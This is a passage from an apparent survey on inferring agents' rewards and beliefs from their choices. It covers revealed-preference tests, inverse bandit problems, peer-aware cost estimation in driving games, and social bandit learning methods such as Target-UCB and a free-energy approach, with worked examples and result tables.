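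Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains the general test, which Afriat published in 1967. Let αₖ be the list of prices in round k and βₖ the quantities chosen. The choices fit some preference if and only if there are numbers uₖ and λₖ > 0 for each round such that

uₛ − uₖ ≤ λₖ αₖ · (βₛ − βₖ)

for every pair of rounds. Here uₖ is the value of what the teammate chose in round k, and λₖ is the value of one more hour in that round. In the example, the inequalities require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. For longer records, a linear program can check whether suitable numbers exist. If they do, they also provide a utility function that explains the choices, although many others would explain them too.

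The test only works if prices vary. If prices never change and the teammate always spends its whole budget, every record passes, because the teammate could be indifferent between the options it chose. A record without prices, such as A, A, B, A, can therefore never fail.

Measurement errors can make a consistent teammate look inconsistent. To account for this, Krishnamurthy's detector finds the smallest τ that makes the inequalities solvable when added to αₖ · (βₛ − βₖ). In the example, τ is 2. The observer then simulates its own measurement errors many times, each time recording the largest distortion in any pair of rounds. If this distortion is at least τ in less than, say, 5% of the simulations, the observer rejects the hypothesis that the teammate has a consistent preference.

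Suppose the observer's readings of each quantity have normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 0.2 units, errors alone would produce a distortion of 2 about 0.2% of the time, so the observer would reject consistency. If it is 1 unit, errors alone would produce that distortion about half the time, so the observer would have no grounds for rejecting consistency.

The detector limits false alarms to the chosen rate, here 5%. If the true choices fit some preference, an allowance equal to the largest actual distortion is always enough, so τ can't exceed it. The guarantee doesn't cover the opposite mistake, which is accepting a teammate who has no consistent preference. An observer who controls the prices can choose them to make that mistake less likely, and Krishnamurthy gives an algorithm for this.

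Afriat's test also assumes that the teammate always makes the best choice it can. A teammate who follows the Boltzmann rule sometimes doesn't, so that teammate can fail the test even when the record is perfect. A more lenient test measures the largest share of rounds that fits a single preference. In the example this is one half, since either round is consistent on its own.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, extend the test to groups that share a budget. They call a group coordinated if its choices are Pareto-efficient, meaning no member could do better without another doing worse. The test checks Afriat's inequalities for every member. With noisy data, the detector uses the largest allowance any member needs and again limits the false-alarm rate. The main application is using radar to determine whether several drones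 are working together.

Passing this test is weak evidence of coordination in the ordinary sense. Suppose each drone has a fixed share of the budget and spends it as well as it can, without communicating with the others. No drone could then gain without a larger share, which would have to come from another drone, so the group passes. Snow and Krishnamurthy's simulation compared three coordinated drones with three that responded at random. That comparison shows whether the detector can recognise purposeful behaviour, but not whether it can distinguish teamwork from drones that each act sensibly on their own.

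They also propose a way to estimate the drones' preferences when the distribution of the errors is unknown. It chooses the estimates that do best in the worst case, over all distributions within a certain distance of the recorded data. They report that this reduces both the worst-case and the average error, but the method could require a lot of computation for large problems. With three drones and ten rounds, the upper limit on its iterations grows with the 62nd power of the accuracy required.

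### How much do missing and corrupted observations cost a learner?

Sometimes an agent needs to predict others' choices well enough to respond, without knowing the rewards behind them. Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, tested how this ability gets worse when observation is poorer. A learner plays 1,000 rounds against three opponents, one at a time, in games with three actions per player. The opponents change their behaviour every 200 rounds, and occasionally in between. After a change, an opponent at first chooses at random, then over 80 rounds shifts to choosing a preferred action 80% of the time.

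The method, ESL, assumes there are a few types of behaviour, each with its own probabilities for the three actions. After each observed action, it updates the probability that the opponent is of each type. After every two observations, it also adjusts the types themselves. It then chooses its own action by the Boltzmann rule, based on the opponent's predicted actions.

Shukla and colleagues measured post-switch regret, which covers only the encounters within 100 rounds of a change. For each encounter, they subtracted what the learner received from the average payoff of the best response to the opponent's true probabilities. If the best response would earn 2 on average and the learner gets 1.5, that encounter adds 0.5 to the regret.

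They compared ESL with six other methods in twelve games, with ten runs of each. In one set of tests, the learner saw the opponent's action in only 80%, 60% or 40% of encounters. In another, it saw every action but misread 5%, 10% or 20% of them, with each wrong reading equally likely. It treated every reading as correct. The table shows the four best methods, and lower figures are better. "Online EM" re-estimates the types from the last 50 observations, "fixed types" updates only its beliefs about each opponent, and "switch-aware" does the same but also expects occasional changes.

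| Observation | ESL | Online EM | Fixed types | Switch-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 163.0 | 187.1 | 203.6 | 207.8 |
| 80% visible | 167.7 | 189.1 | 202.8 | 212.8 |
| 60% visible | 173.1 | 192.2 | 203.2 | 221.9 |
| 40% visible | 182.4 | 196.2 | 205.3 | 236.1 |
| 5% misread | 164.2 | 187.1 | 200.8 | 208.6 |
| 10% misread | 171.0 | 188.7 | 199.6 | 211.3 |
| 20% misread | 177.0 | 190.7 | 195.3 | 218.4 |

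ESL had the lowest average regret at every level of observation quality, but its lead shrank as observation got worse. Losing 60% of the observations raised ESL's regret by 12% but barely changed that of the fixed-type method, probably because ESL needs new observations to adjust its types. In cooperative games at 40% visibility, the fixed-type method had negligibly lower regret than ESL (105.8 versus 106.3). With 20% of observations misread, its average regret was 18 higher than ESL's, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no difference.

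The results behind these averages also differ widely between games. With complete observation, ESL did best in eight of the twelve games, but more than 70% of its overall lead over online EM came from one adversarial game with unusually large payoffs, based on Shukla and colleagues' game-by-game results. In a separate set of twelve games with payoffs rescaled to between −1 and 1, ESL still had the lowest average regret, at 155, compared with about 171 for each of the other three methods. In the cooperative games of that set, the methods with fixed types did slightly better.

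With complete observation, the switch-aware method predicted opponents' actions best but had the highest regret of the four methods, so better predictions did not always lead to better responses.

These tests used fairly harmless kinds of bad observation. The learner knew which actions it had missed, it was equally likely to miss any of them, and the misreadings didn't favor any action. At a 20% error rate, an action that an opponent chooses 80% of the time appears 66% of the time. It still appears to be the most common action by a wide margin, so the best response often stays the same. The results might be much worse if some actions were harder to see than others.

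### What must the observer know about its sensor?

| Method | What the observer must know | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible parts only | Which stretches it missed, and that the rest is correct | Unnoticed gaps look like things the teammate avoids, and misreadings count as real choices |
| EM with sound, and marginal MAP | The probability of each reading for every true state and action | It corrects too much or too little |
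| Detector for consistent preferences | The distribution of measurement errors | If the errors are larger than assumed, false alarms can exceed the limit; if they are smaller, more inconsistent teammates pass |
| Worst-case estimation of preferences | A limit on the size of the errors, and how far the recorded data may be from the truth | Too small a distance gives too little protection, and too large a distance makes the estimates needlessly cautious |
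| ESL as tested | Which actions it missed | Misreadings blur the types it learns |

Overestimating the error rate can do more harm than ignoring errors altogether. In the earlier example, misreading 10% of choices lowered the recorded share of A from 80% to 74%. An observer who ignores the errors gets log-odds that are about a quarter too low. One who assumes an error rate of 20% infers that the teammate picks A 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.20 instead of 1.39, almost 60% too high. At an assumed rate of 26%, the observer would conclude that the teammate always picks A. Any higher rate would imply a share above 100%, so the observer could tell that something was wrong, but nothing in the record would reveal the error at 20%.

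An accurate sensor model can also become inaccurate later. Suresh and Doshi's estimate of 30% included errors caused by changing light, so the same camera could have a different error rate on another day.

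## What can be inferred from a teammate who is still learning?

Most of the methods so far assume that the teammate already knows how good its options are. A teammate who is still learning chooses partly to find out, and its early choices also depend on luck. An observer who applies the Boltzmann rule can therefore mistake exploration or luck for a preference.

A teammate that is still learning also gives the observer a clue about how much better one option is than another. When a fully informed teammate always picks option A over option B, the observer learns only that A is at least as good as B. A teammate that is still learning has to try B, and it needs many more tries to give up on B when B's reward is slightly lower than A's than when it is far lower.

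In 2019, Jacq and colleagues proposed inferring a learner's reward in sequential tasks from how its behaviour changes as it improves, which they called "learning from a learner". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes a version in which the observer sees a series of the learner's policies, with sample behaviour from each. The observer then looks for a reward that explains every change from one policy to the next, not just the final policy. Bandit problems allow a simpler version, in which the observer needs only one sequence of choices.

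### The inverse bandit problem

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, define the inverse bandit problem as estimating every option's reward from one learner's choices, without seeing any payoffs. The learner has low regret, meaning that its total shortfall from always choosing the best option grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Choices can't reveal how high the rewards are overall, so Guo and colleagues assume that the observer knows the best option's average reward, but not which option it is. Without knowing that reward, the observer can still estimate how far each option's average reward falls below it.

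They first prove a limit that applies to every method and every learner. If the learner tries a worse option n times, and E[n] is the average of n over many runs, the expected error in that option's estimated reward is at least

(1/16) · min(1/√E[n], 1).

More precisely, for any bandit problem with payoffs of 0 or 1 and rewards between 0.25 and 0.75, there is a second problem such that every method has at least this much error on one of the two. The learner's choices can't contain more information about B than the payoffs it got from B, and even an observer who saw those payoffs would have an error of order 1/√n. For 100 tries this lower bound is only 0.006, but real errors are usually larger. For example, averaging 100 payoffs typically gives an error of about 0.04 when the reward is near 0.5.

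Better learners therefore reveal less. With two options, regret is the gap between them times the number of times the learner tries the worse one, so a learner with lower regret has tried it less. The lower limit on estimation error halves only when the number of tries quadruples. A UCB learner's tries of a worse option grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it would need a trillion rounds to try that option four times as often as it did in the first thousand.

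### Why counting choices is not enough

An observer cannot always estimate the gap between two options' average rewards from a teammate's choices, even if the teammate has low regret. Suppose the teammate picks between A and B at random for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds, then sticks with whichever had the higher average reward. This "explore-then-commit" learner can have low regret, but its random picks contain no information about the rewards, and its other 900 choices show only which option it committed to. If it commits to A, those choices look the same whether A is better by 0.1 or by 0.5. To estimate the gap, the observer needs a learner whose exploration depends on the payoffs it finds.

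UCB is one such learner. It tries a worse option roughly log T / Δ² times, up to a constant, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap. An observer might therefore estimate the gap as

C₀ √(log T / n)

for some fixed number C₀. Guo and colleagues show that this estimator is not consistent, which means that its error does not shrink to zero as the record gets longer. The counts are enough to rank the options, but the right constant depends on details of the learner's algorithm. In 10,000 rounds, for example, 100 tries of B suggest a gap of about 0.39 if the learner uses UCB, but 0.86 if it uses the elimination algorithm described next. Watching for longer does not correct a wrong constant.

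### What a switch reveals

Guo and colleagues instead use the moment when the learner switches away from an option. The simpler case is successive elimination, in which the learner tries all remaining options in turn. It drops an option once that option's average payoff is below the best average by at least twice the margin √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of times each remaining option has been tried. The gap between B and the best option reaches this threshold when the learner drops B, so the gap is about twice the margin at that point. With 10,000 rounds, dropping B after 100 tries of each option implies a gap of about 2 × 0.43 = 0.86, and dropping it after 400 tries of each implies a gap of about 0.43.

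A UCB learner never drops an option for good. When it switches from B back to A, the two options' totals of average payoff and margin must be nearly equal:

average of A + margin of A ≈ average of B + margin of B.

The gap between the averages therefore roughly equals B's margin minus A's, and the observer can calculate both margins from the number of tries. When the UCB learner in the first section returns to A after its 33 picks of B, B's margin is 0.57 and A's is 0.37. The difference of 0.20 matches the gap between A's average of 0.6 and B's average of 0.4, neither of which the observer saw.

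Guo and colleagues use the last such switch, when the learner's averages are most accurate. Suppose the learner has 10,000 rounds and tries B 100 times and A 9,900 times. The margins are

√(2 log 10,000 / 100) = 0.43 and √(2 log 10,000 / 9,900) = 0.04,

so the gap is about 0.39. The last switch usually comes somewhat before the end, but this hardly matters because A's margin is already so small.

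For K options and a long enough record, they prove that the expected error of both estimators is at most of order

√(log(E[n]√K) / E[n]).

This matches the lower limit except for the logarithm. If an observer knows the learner's algorithm, it can learn the rewards almost as fast without seeing any payoffs as it could by seeing them all. If it knows the type of algorithm but not the constant in the margins, it can still learn the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that B falls short of A by twice as much as C does, but not their absolute sizes. The same is true of the Boltzmann rule when β is unknown.

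The estimator also depends on a complete record. Missing choices of A and B equally often biases the estimate for a UCB learner, whereas for a fully informed teammate it only reduced the amount of data. An observer who records half of all choices sees 50 tries of B and 4,950 of A, and infers a gap of 0.55 instead of 0.39. Dividing the counts by the detection probability fixes this. Even rare misreadings can bias the estimate, because the learner picks A so much more often than B. If the observer misreads 1% of choices, 99 choices of A look like choices of B, which almost doubles B's count and lowers the inferred gap to 0.26.

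### Tests on simulated learners

Guo and colleagues simulated learners with two options whose rewards were 1 and 0.5, and widened the learners' margins by different amounts to vary how much they explored. For UCB, the squared error of the estimate was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's regret, as the theory predicts. With four options whose rewards were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the worst option was the hardest to estimate, because the learner tried it least.

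They also used two sets of rewards from real research. The first came from a study of 224 ways of charging a battery. A laboratory looking for the method that makes batteries last longest might use UCB to choose which one to test next. Someone who later saw only the order of the tests could estimate how long batteries last under every method, without repeating the experiments. With 20 charging methods, the estimates improved as the record got longer. Battery lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles at high temperatures and from 901 to 962 at low ones. When a method had a similar lifetime at both temperatures, that lifetime was easier to estimate at low temperatures, where the method was closer to the best one and the learner tried it more often.

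The second dataset came from a study in which researchers switched off about 13,000 fruit-fly genes one at a time to see how each affected the influenza virus. Guo and colleagues tracked the estimate for one gene while the learner chose among 100, 200 or 400 genes. The number of genes made little difference to the error in that estimate.

In both tests, a simulated UCB learner made the choices, and the observer knew its settings. The tests therefore show that the estimator can handle realistic rewards, but they don't show whether it works when the learner's method is unknown. Guo and colleagues leave to future work learners that choose partly at random, as people do.

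Their method also treats each option separately, so choices of C give no information about B. In *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Guha, James and colleagues (2024) study problems where each reward is a weighted sum of the option's features, so one option can give information about similar ones. They also infer rewards from a single run of a learner, in this case one that eliminates options in phases. They test the method on synthetic data and on a demonstration built from MovieLens, a set of film ratings.

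### Recovering beliefs instead of true rewards

Sometimes the observer needs to know what the learner believes about the rewards more than what the rewards truly are. A teammate who has had bad luck with B will avoid it, so an observer who wants to predict the next choice needs to know how bad the teammate thinks B is. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to recover the differences in reward that the learner currently believes exist between the options.

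They study learners that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their beliefs. Thompson sampling works this way, but its probabilities are hard to convert back into beliefs when there are many options. Petriconi and colleagues use an approximation in which the learner picks option a with probability

q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a)).

Here μ(a) is the learner's estimate of the reward and σ(a) is its uncertainty about that estimate. The function v is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

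If payoffs have normally distributed noise, the uncertainty σ depends only on the learner's initial uncertainty, the size of the noise and the number of tries. The observer can therefore calculate it without seeing a payoff. Reversing the formula for each option and subtracting removes the unknown κ:

μ(A) − μ(B) = σ(A) · v⁻¹(q(A)) − σ(B) · v⁻¹(q(B)).

Suppose the teammate picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and its uncertainties are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. If the initial uncertainty and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, this means that it has tried A 99 times and B 24 times. On the normal curve, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 correspond to 0.524 and −0.524, so the believed gap is

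0.1 × 0.524 + 0.2 × 0.524 = 0.157,

or about 0.16.

The true gap may be quite different from the teammate's estimate. The teammate's uncertainty about the difference is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, so its 95% range for the true gap runs from −0.28 to 0.60. Even an observer who recovers the teammate's belief perfectly knows no more about the true rewards than the teammate does. Knowing the belief is enough to predict the teammate's choices, but an observer who wants to help, or to choose for itself, may need better information about the rewards.

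### Stability and coverage

The calculation works best while the teammate still picks both options fairly often. Once the teammate almost always picks A, very different beliefs about B lead to nearly the same behaviour, so small errors in the estimated probability of picking A matter more. In the example, estimating that probability as 0.71 instead of 0.70 changes the believed gap by only 0.009. With the same uncertainties, estimating it as 0.99 instead of 0.98 changes the gap by 0.08, because the normal curve is nearly flat there.

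Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the teammate picks something other than its most frequent choice, and in which both the chosen option and the most frequent one have at least a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes each estimate more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use, which they call the trade-off between stability and coverage. As the teammate settles on one option, the usable rounds run out.

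If the observer knows each probability to within η, the error in a believed gap is at most

(σ(A) + σ(B)) · c · η,

where c is the steepest slope of v⁻¹ over the range where the probabilities could lie. In the example, knowing the probabilities to within 0.05 gives c = 3.15, so the believed gap of 0.157 is off by at most 0.047.

Petriconi and colleagues also bound the average error over the whole record, and for a no-regret learner this bound shrinks towards zero. However, the average counts every unused round as having no error. In a simulation with eight options, the average became very small mainly because few rounds qualified, and Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading this as better inference.

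The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, since a single choice doesn't reveal its probability. This is easier if the learner updates its beliefs only after each batch of choices, because the share of each option within a batch then estimates its probability. With four options and 20,000 rounds, Petriconi and colleagues' formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.094 of the true probability for batches of 500, and within 0.043 for batches of 2,000. Larger batches generally reduced the errors in the simulations too, but they make the learner slower to use what it has learned. Without batches, the observer can use the shares over the last 20 to 100 choices. Petriconi and colleagues tested this but offer no guarantee, because the learner's beliefs may change during those choices.

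The inferred belief also depends on the assumed choice rule. The other curve they study gives a gap of 0.215 in the same example, and exact Thompson sampling gives 0.117. In their simulations, using the wrong curve caused limited error. They also gave the observer the exact choice probabilities of three standard randomised algorithms that don't follow the formula exactly. With two or four options, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling. A wrong assumption about the learner's initial uncertainty mattered less as the learner gained experience.

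### When everyone is learning about everyone else

A teammate may be trying to infer the observer's aims while the observer is trying to infer theirs. Suppose two cars approach a junction. The first driver is in a hurry, but the second expects the first to be cautious and doesn't slow down. If the first driver assumes that the second knows about the hurry, the second will seem reckless rather than misinformed.

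Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, propose a method called N-PACE to avoid this mistake. Each agent keeps an estimate of the other's aim, and also an estimate of what the other currently believes about its own aim. At every step, each agent does the following:

1. It plans its action from its own true aim and its estimate of the other's aim.
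2. It predicts the other's action from its estimate of the other's aim and the other's current belief about it.
3. It compares this prediction with what the other did and corrects its estimate of the other's aim. It also works out how its own action will have changed the other's belief.

Agents can also signal their aims. An agent does this by adding a penalty to its cost function for any error in the other agent's belief about it, so it makes some extra effort to show its aim.

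Soltanian and Zhang tested these ideas in 300 simulated encounters at an intersection. Each car had an unknown level of aggressiveness, and the same 300 pairs of levels served for every method:

| Method | Collisions | Average time to cross (seconds) | Average control effort (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars know each other's aims | 0 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Each assumes that the other is fully informed | 13 | 1.59 | 4.92 |
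| Each prepares for the worst case | 2 | 1.65 | 6.23 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.60 | 4.86 |
| N-PACE with signalling (penalty weight 1) | 0 | 1.50 | 5.44 |

The difference between four collisions and none could be luck, but signalling also made the cars cross almost exactly as fast as fully informed cars. Signalling took about 12% more control effort than N-PACE alone. It could also mislead an outside observer, because a car that brakes early to show that it is cautious may look more cautious than it is.

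In another simulation, two agents shared control of a lunar lander. One controlled the angle and knew only the horizontal position of the landing site, while the other controlled the thrust and knew only the vertical position. They landed close to the site with N-PACE, but missed it when each assumed the other knew both positions.

N-PACE requires each agent to know how the other learns and what it believed at the start. The estimate of those starting beliefs doesn't have to be exact. In a lane-merging test, the agents misjudged each other's starting beliefs by up to 70% and still found the true aims in all 50 runs, although larger errors began to cause failures. The learning rule is harder to know when the other agent is a person, and Soltanian and Zhang leave the problem of learning it to future work.

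### How much must the observer know about the learning rule?

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves that an observer who knows only that the learner has low regret can find the best option but, in general, nothing more. Suppose a teammate picks A in every round. These choices have zero regret if A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, but also if both give 0.5. The observer sees the same choices in both cases, so however long they watch, any estimate of the rewards will be wrong in at least one of them.

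Finding the best option is easier, because the observer can guess that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's regret.

The observer can recover the gaps under the stronger assumption that the learner follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and that its estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. The observer then applies the usual log formula to the share of each option over the whole record, as if the learner had known the rewards all along. If the learner's errors add up to no more than about √T over T rounds, the observer's add up to about √(T log T), so the observer's average error shrinks to zero as T grows. The early choices have little effect on the result in the long run because later ones outnumber them.

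This result doesn't depend on exploration, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β describes an inability to choose perfectly, not how an agent explores. This teammate reveals the gaps because it keeps picking worse options even after it has learned the rewards. In tasks with several states, the same method recovers only differences between the long-run values of actions within each state, so the ambiguity between immediate and future rewards remains.

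An observer can therefore infer from a teammate's exploration how much worse an option is, but only if the observer knows how the teammate explores. Suppose a teammate alternates between A and B for 200 rounds and then picks A for the remaining 9,800. If it uses successive elimination with the margins given earlier, B is worse by about 0.86. If it had always planned to stop exploring after 200 rounds, the same choices are consistent with almost any gap.

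Watching the teammate learn about other sets of options could separate these explanations, because elimination takes longer when the options have similar rewards, while a fixed plan always ends at the same round. The observer may be able to look up the algorithm if the teammate is a program, but has to infer a person's learning rule along with their rewards. This again raises the problem of separating preferences from flaws.

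## How can an agent learn faster from choices whose payoffs it cannot see?

An observer may face the same options as its teammate and want to know only which is best for its own purposes, like a newcomer to a town who looks at which restaurants are full. It can then use the teammate's choices as hints about what to try, without estimating the teammate's rewards. Unlike an agent that only observes, it can eventually detect a misleading hint from its own payoffs.

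### Copying the most popular option

If the observer and the teammate have the same rewards, the observer hardly needs to see its own payoffs. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, study a "free rider" that always picks the option its teammate has picked most often so far. Even the best methods for learning alone have regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that if the teammate uses UCB, the free rider's regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are.

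The free rider does better than the teammate it copies because the teammate keeps going back to worse options to check them. The free rider makes a mistake only if at least half of the teammate's choices so far were worse options. If the teammate is a UCB learner, the probability of this falls so fast that the free rider's expected number of mistakes is finite.

A teammate can have low average regret and still be unsafe to copy. Suppose a teammate normally uses UCB but occasionally spends a very long stretch choosing the option that looks worst. If these stretches are rare enough, the teammate's average regret still grows only as log T. But each stretch makes a bad option the most popular, and the free rider copies it, so the free rider's regret no longer stays below a fixed limit.

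A more common problem is that the teammate wants something different. Jung and colleagues give an example in which option A always pays 0 and option B pays either 1 or −1. There are two possibilities:

- B pays 1 a third of the time, to both agents.
- B pays the observer 1 two thirds of the time, but the teammate has the opposite taste, so it gets 1 only a third of the time.

The teammate's experience is the same in both cases, so its behaviour is too. The observer should pick A in the first case and B in the second, but if it doesn't know the teammate's taste, it can find out which case it is in only by trying B. The observer's regret must then grow with log T, as if it were alone, even if it can see the teammate's payoffs. Jung and colleagues also show that knowing everyone's tastes but not their payoffs can leave the observer no better off.

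No method can therefore guarantee a large gain from every teammate. A good method lets the agent gain a lot from relevant teammates without losing much when a teammate is irrelevant.

### Optimism about popular options

One approach is to keep learning from payoffs but let the teammate's choices decide where to explore. Lupu, Durand and Precup (2018), in *Leveraging Observational Learning for Exploration in Bandits*, do this with a method called Target-UCB. The observer picks the option with the highest value of

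m(a) + √(C log t / N(a)) · √(max(Ñ(a) − N(a), 0) / Ñ(a)),

where m(a) is the observer's average payoff from option a, N(a) is how often it has tried that option, and Ñ(a) is how often the teammate has. The first square root is UCB's usual margin for uncertainty if C = 2. The second shrinks that margin, and removes it once the observer has tried the option as often as the teammate. In effect, the observer gives the benefit of the doubt only to options that the teammate picks more often than it does.

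Suppose that after 100 rounds the observer has chosen A 60 times and B 40 times, while the teammate has chosen A 90 times and B 10 times. The observer's average payoff is 0.6 from A and 0.7 from B.

| Option | Average payoff | UCB margin | Target-UCB margin | UCB total | Target-UCB total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.70 |

UCB would pick B, but Target-UCB picks A because the teammate likes it. If the teammate is right and the observer has been unlucky with A, picking A saves time. If A is worse for the observer and its average stays at 0.6, the margin shrinks as the observer catches up with the teammate, and the observer returns to B after about 80 rounds.

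Lupu and colleagues prove that with two options the regret grows only with log T, as long as the teammate picks the observer's best option enough times and at least some fixed share of the time. That share can be small, so the guarantee holds even if the teammate doesn't favour the best option, but the observer benefits only if the teammate does. With C = 2 and a gap of Δ between the options, the main term in the upper limit on regret is 4 log T / Δ if the teammate rarely picks the worse option, compared with 8 log T / Δ for UCB. It rises to 12 log T / Δ if the teammate picks the best option only half the time. In a fuller analysis, *Leveraging Observations in Bandits*, Lupu, Durand and Precup (2019) also find that regret remains of order log T with a very poor teammate.

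The guarantee fails if the teammate never picks the observer's best option. That option then gets no margin, and a single bad result can make the observer abandon it permanently. Suppose it pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The observer's first try then has a 10% chance of paying nothing. If that happens, the observer never tries the option again once another option pays 1, because the other option's average is then higher.

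In simulations with two options worth 0.9 and 0.8, Lupu and colleagues varied how often the teammate picked the better one, from 0.1% to 90% of the time. Target-UCB learned faster with better teammates and still learned with the worst. An agent that copied the most popular option did not recover from a bad teammate. They acknowledge that a bad teammate can make Target-UCB do worse than plain UCB, and that the method cannot detect when this happens.

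Zong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Social Bandit Learning*, proposed a related method called OUCB, which also builds on UCB and is optimistic about whatever the other agents do on average. Both methods can handle several teammates by pooling their choices, which works well if the group as a whole favours the observer's best option. But if one teammate always picks the best of ten options, three always pick the worst and two choose at random, the worst option makes up 53% of the pooled choices and the best only 20%.

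### Deciding whom to follow

The free-energy method in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* judges each teammate separately. Its name comes from physics, where free energy describes a trade-off between energy and disorder. In each round, the observer does the following:

1. It works out its own Thompson-sampling policy, which gives the probability that each option is the best, based only on its own payoffs.
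2. It estimates each teammate's policy from recent choices. After every round it reduces that teammate's old counts by 10% and adds 0.1 to the option just picked, so that recent choices matter most. It then turns the counts into shares and mixes in a small amount of random choice, so that no option has a probability of zero.
3. It combines its own policy with each teammate's to get a candidate policy, in which the probability of option a is π_own(a) · π_other(a)^(1/c) / Z. Here Z is the sum of these products over all options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
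4. It gives each candidate a score of F = −c log Z, where lower is better. It also scores its own policy by putting that policy in the teammate's place.
5. It picks an option from the candidate with the lowest score. If its own policy has the lowest score, it uses ordinary Thompson sampling.

The formula in step 3 gives the policy that best balances closeness to the observer's own policy, closeness to the teammate's, and decisiveness. Decisiveness matters because the optimal policy always picks the same option. The constant c sets how much weight the observer's own experience gets. In a search over settings, 0.5 worked best, which means squaring the teammate's probabilities.

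Suppose the observer slightly prefers A and its teammate clearly prefers B. Leaving out the small amount of random choice, the combination is:

| Option | Observer's policy | Teammate's policy | Own × teammate's² | Candidate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.147 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Z is 0.169 for this teammate, compared with 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³ = 0.160 for the observer's own policy. The scores are therefore 0.89 for the teammate and 0.92 for the observer, so the observer narrowly decides to follow the teammate, which means mostly picking B. A teammate who chose at random would have a Z of 0.111, the lowest any policy can have, so the observer would never prefer a random teammate to itself.

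The observer can also find out that a decisive teammate is useless. Suppose it has long watched a teammate pick the same one of ten options but hasn't tried any itself, so it gives each option a 10% chance of being the best. The Z of a teammate who always picks the same option equals the observer's probability that this option is the best, which is 0.1 here. The observer's own Z is only 0.01, so it follows the teammate. If its first two tries of the option pay 0, the teammate's Z falls to 0.0045 along with that probability. The observer's own Z is now higher, at 0.012, so it goes back to learning for itself.

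In practice, the observer comes to trust a new teammate more slowly than this. It starts with a count of 1 for every option, and with ten options the teammate's real choices take 23 rounds to outweigh these starting values. By then, the observer has some payoffs of its own to judge by.

The paper proves that the method converges to the best policy if c is between 0 and 1. Once the observer is nearly sure which option is best, only a teammate who also picks it nearly every time can score as well as the observer, so following that teammate is harmless. Unlike the theorem for Target-UCB, this one doesn't bound the total regret along the way, so the evidence for low regret comes from simulations.

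### Tests with helpful and unhelpful teammates

The main simulations used ten options that each paid either 0 or 1. On average, the best paid 0.9, the second-best 0.7 and the worst 0.05. Each result was an average over 500 runs of 2,000 rounds. Some teammates followed a fixed rule. Others were learners, including "epsilon-greedy" ones, which usually pick the option that has looked best so far but sometimes try one at random.

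| Teammates | Free-energy method | Target-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| One that always picks the best option | Learns quickly, but usually behind Target-UCB | Usually the best method |
| One that always picks the second-best, always picks the worst, or chooses at random | Soon falls back on Thompson sampling | Poor |
| One learner | Better than Thompson sampling alone, whichever method the learner used | Improves only if the learner is better than UCB |
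| One useful teammate, three that always pick the worst option and two random ones | Follows the useful teammate | Very poor |
| Three learners with different sets of options | Large gain in the first 200 rounds | No such gain |

Target-UCB does best with a perfect teammate because it relies on the teammate's choices from the start, while the free-energy method does so only after some evidence that the teammate is good. With a lower c or other changed settings, the free-energy method could do about as well, but the observer would need a reason to expect a good teammate.

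More surprisingly, an observer can gain from watching a learner no better than itself. The paper's explanation is that the observer can choose between two learners in every run. One Thompson sampler may have bad luck with the best option early, but a second is unlikely to have the same bad luck then. In some runs, even a method that is worse on average finds the best option first.

In the test with different sets of options, each of three epsilon-greedy learners could choose among only three of the ten options, with no overlap between learners. Only one learner had the observer's best option, so the other two settled on options that were worse for the observer. The observer followed that learner more often than it had followed a learner with all ten options, because a learner with only three finds the best one sooner. OUCB and Target-UCB treated all agents as if they faced the same problem,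 and did not benefit much.

The observer could also change which teammate it followed. In one test, one teammate began by always picking the best option and became steadily more random until round 1,000, while another did the opposite. The observer's probability of following each teammate changed along with that teammate's usefulness.

Some of the free-energy method's lead over Target-UCB probably comes from its base algorithm and tuning rather than from watching teammates. It builds on Thompson sampling, which did better than UCB in every test where agents learned alone. The researchers also tuned its settings, but took those of Target-UCB and OUCB from the original papers. Comparing the method with Thompson sampling alone is fairer, and in that comparison it gained from useful teammates and lost little from useless ones. Only one agent in each of these groups watched the others. When every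 agent copies, their choices are no longer independent evidence.

### Hints from an imperfect record

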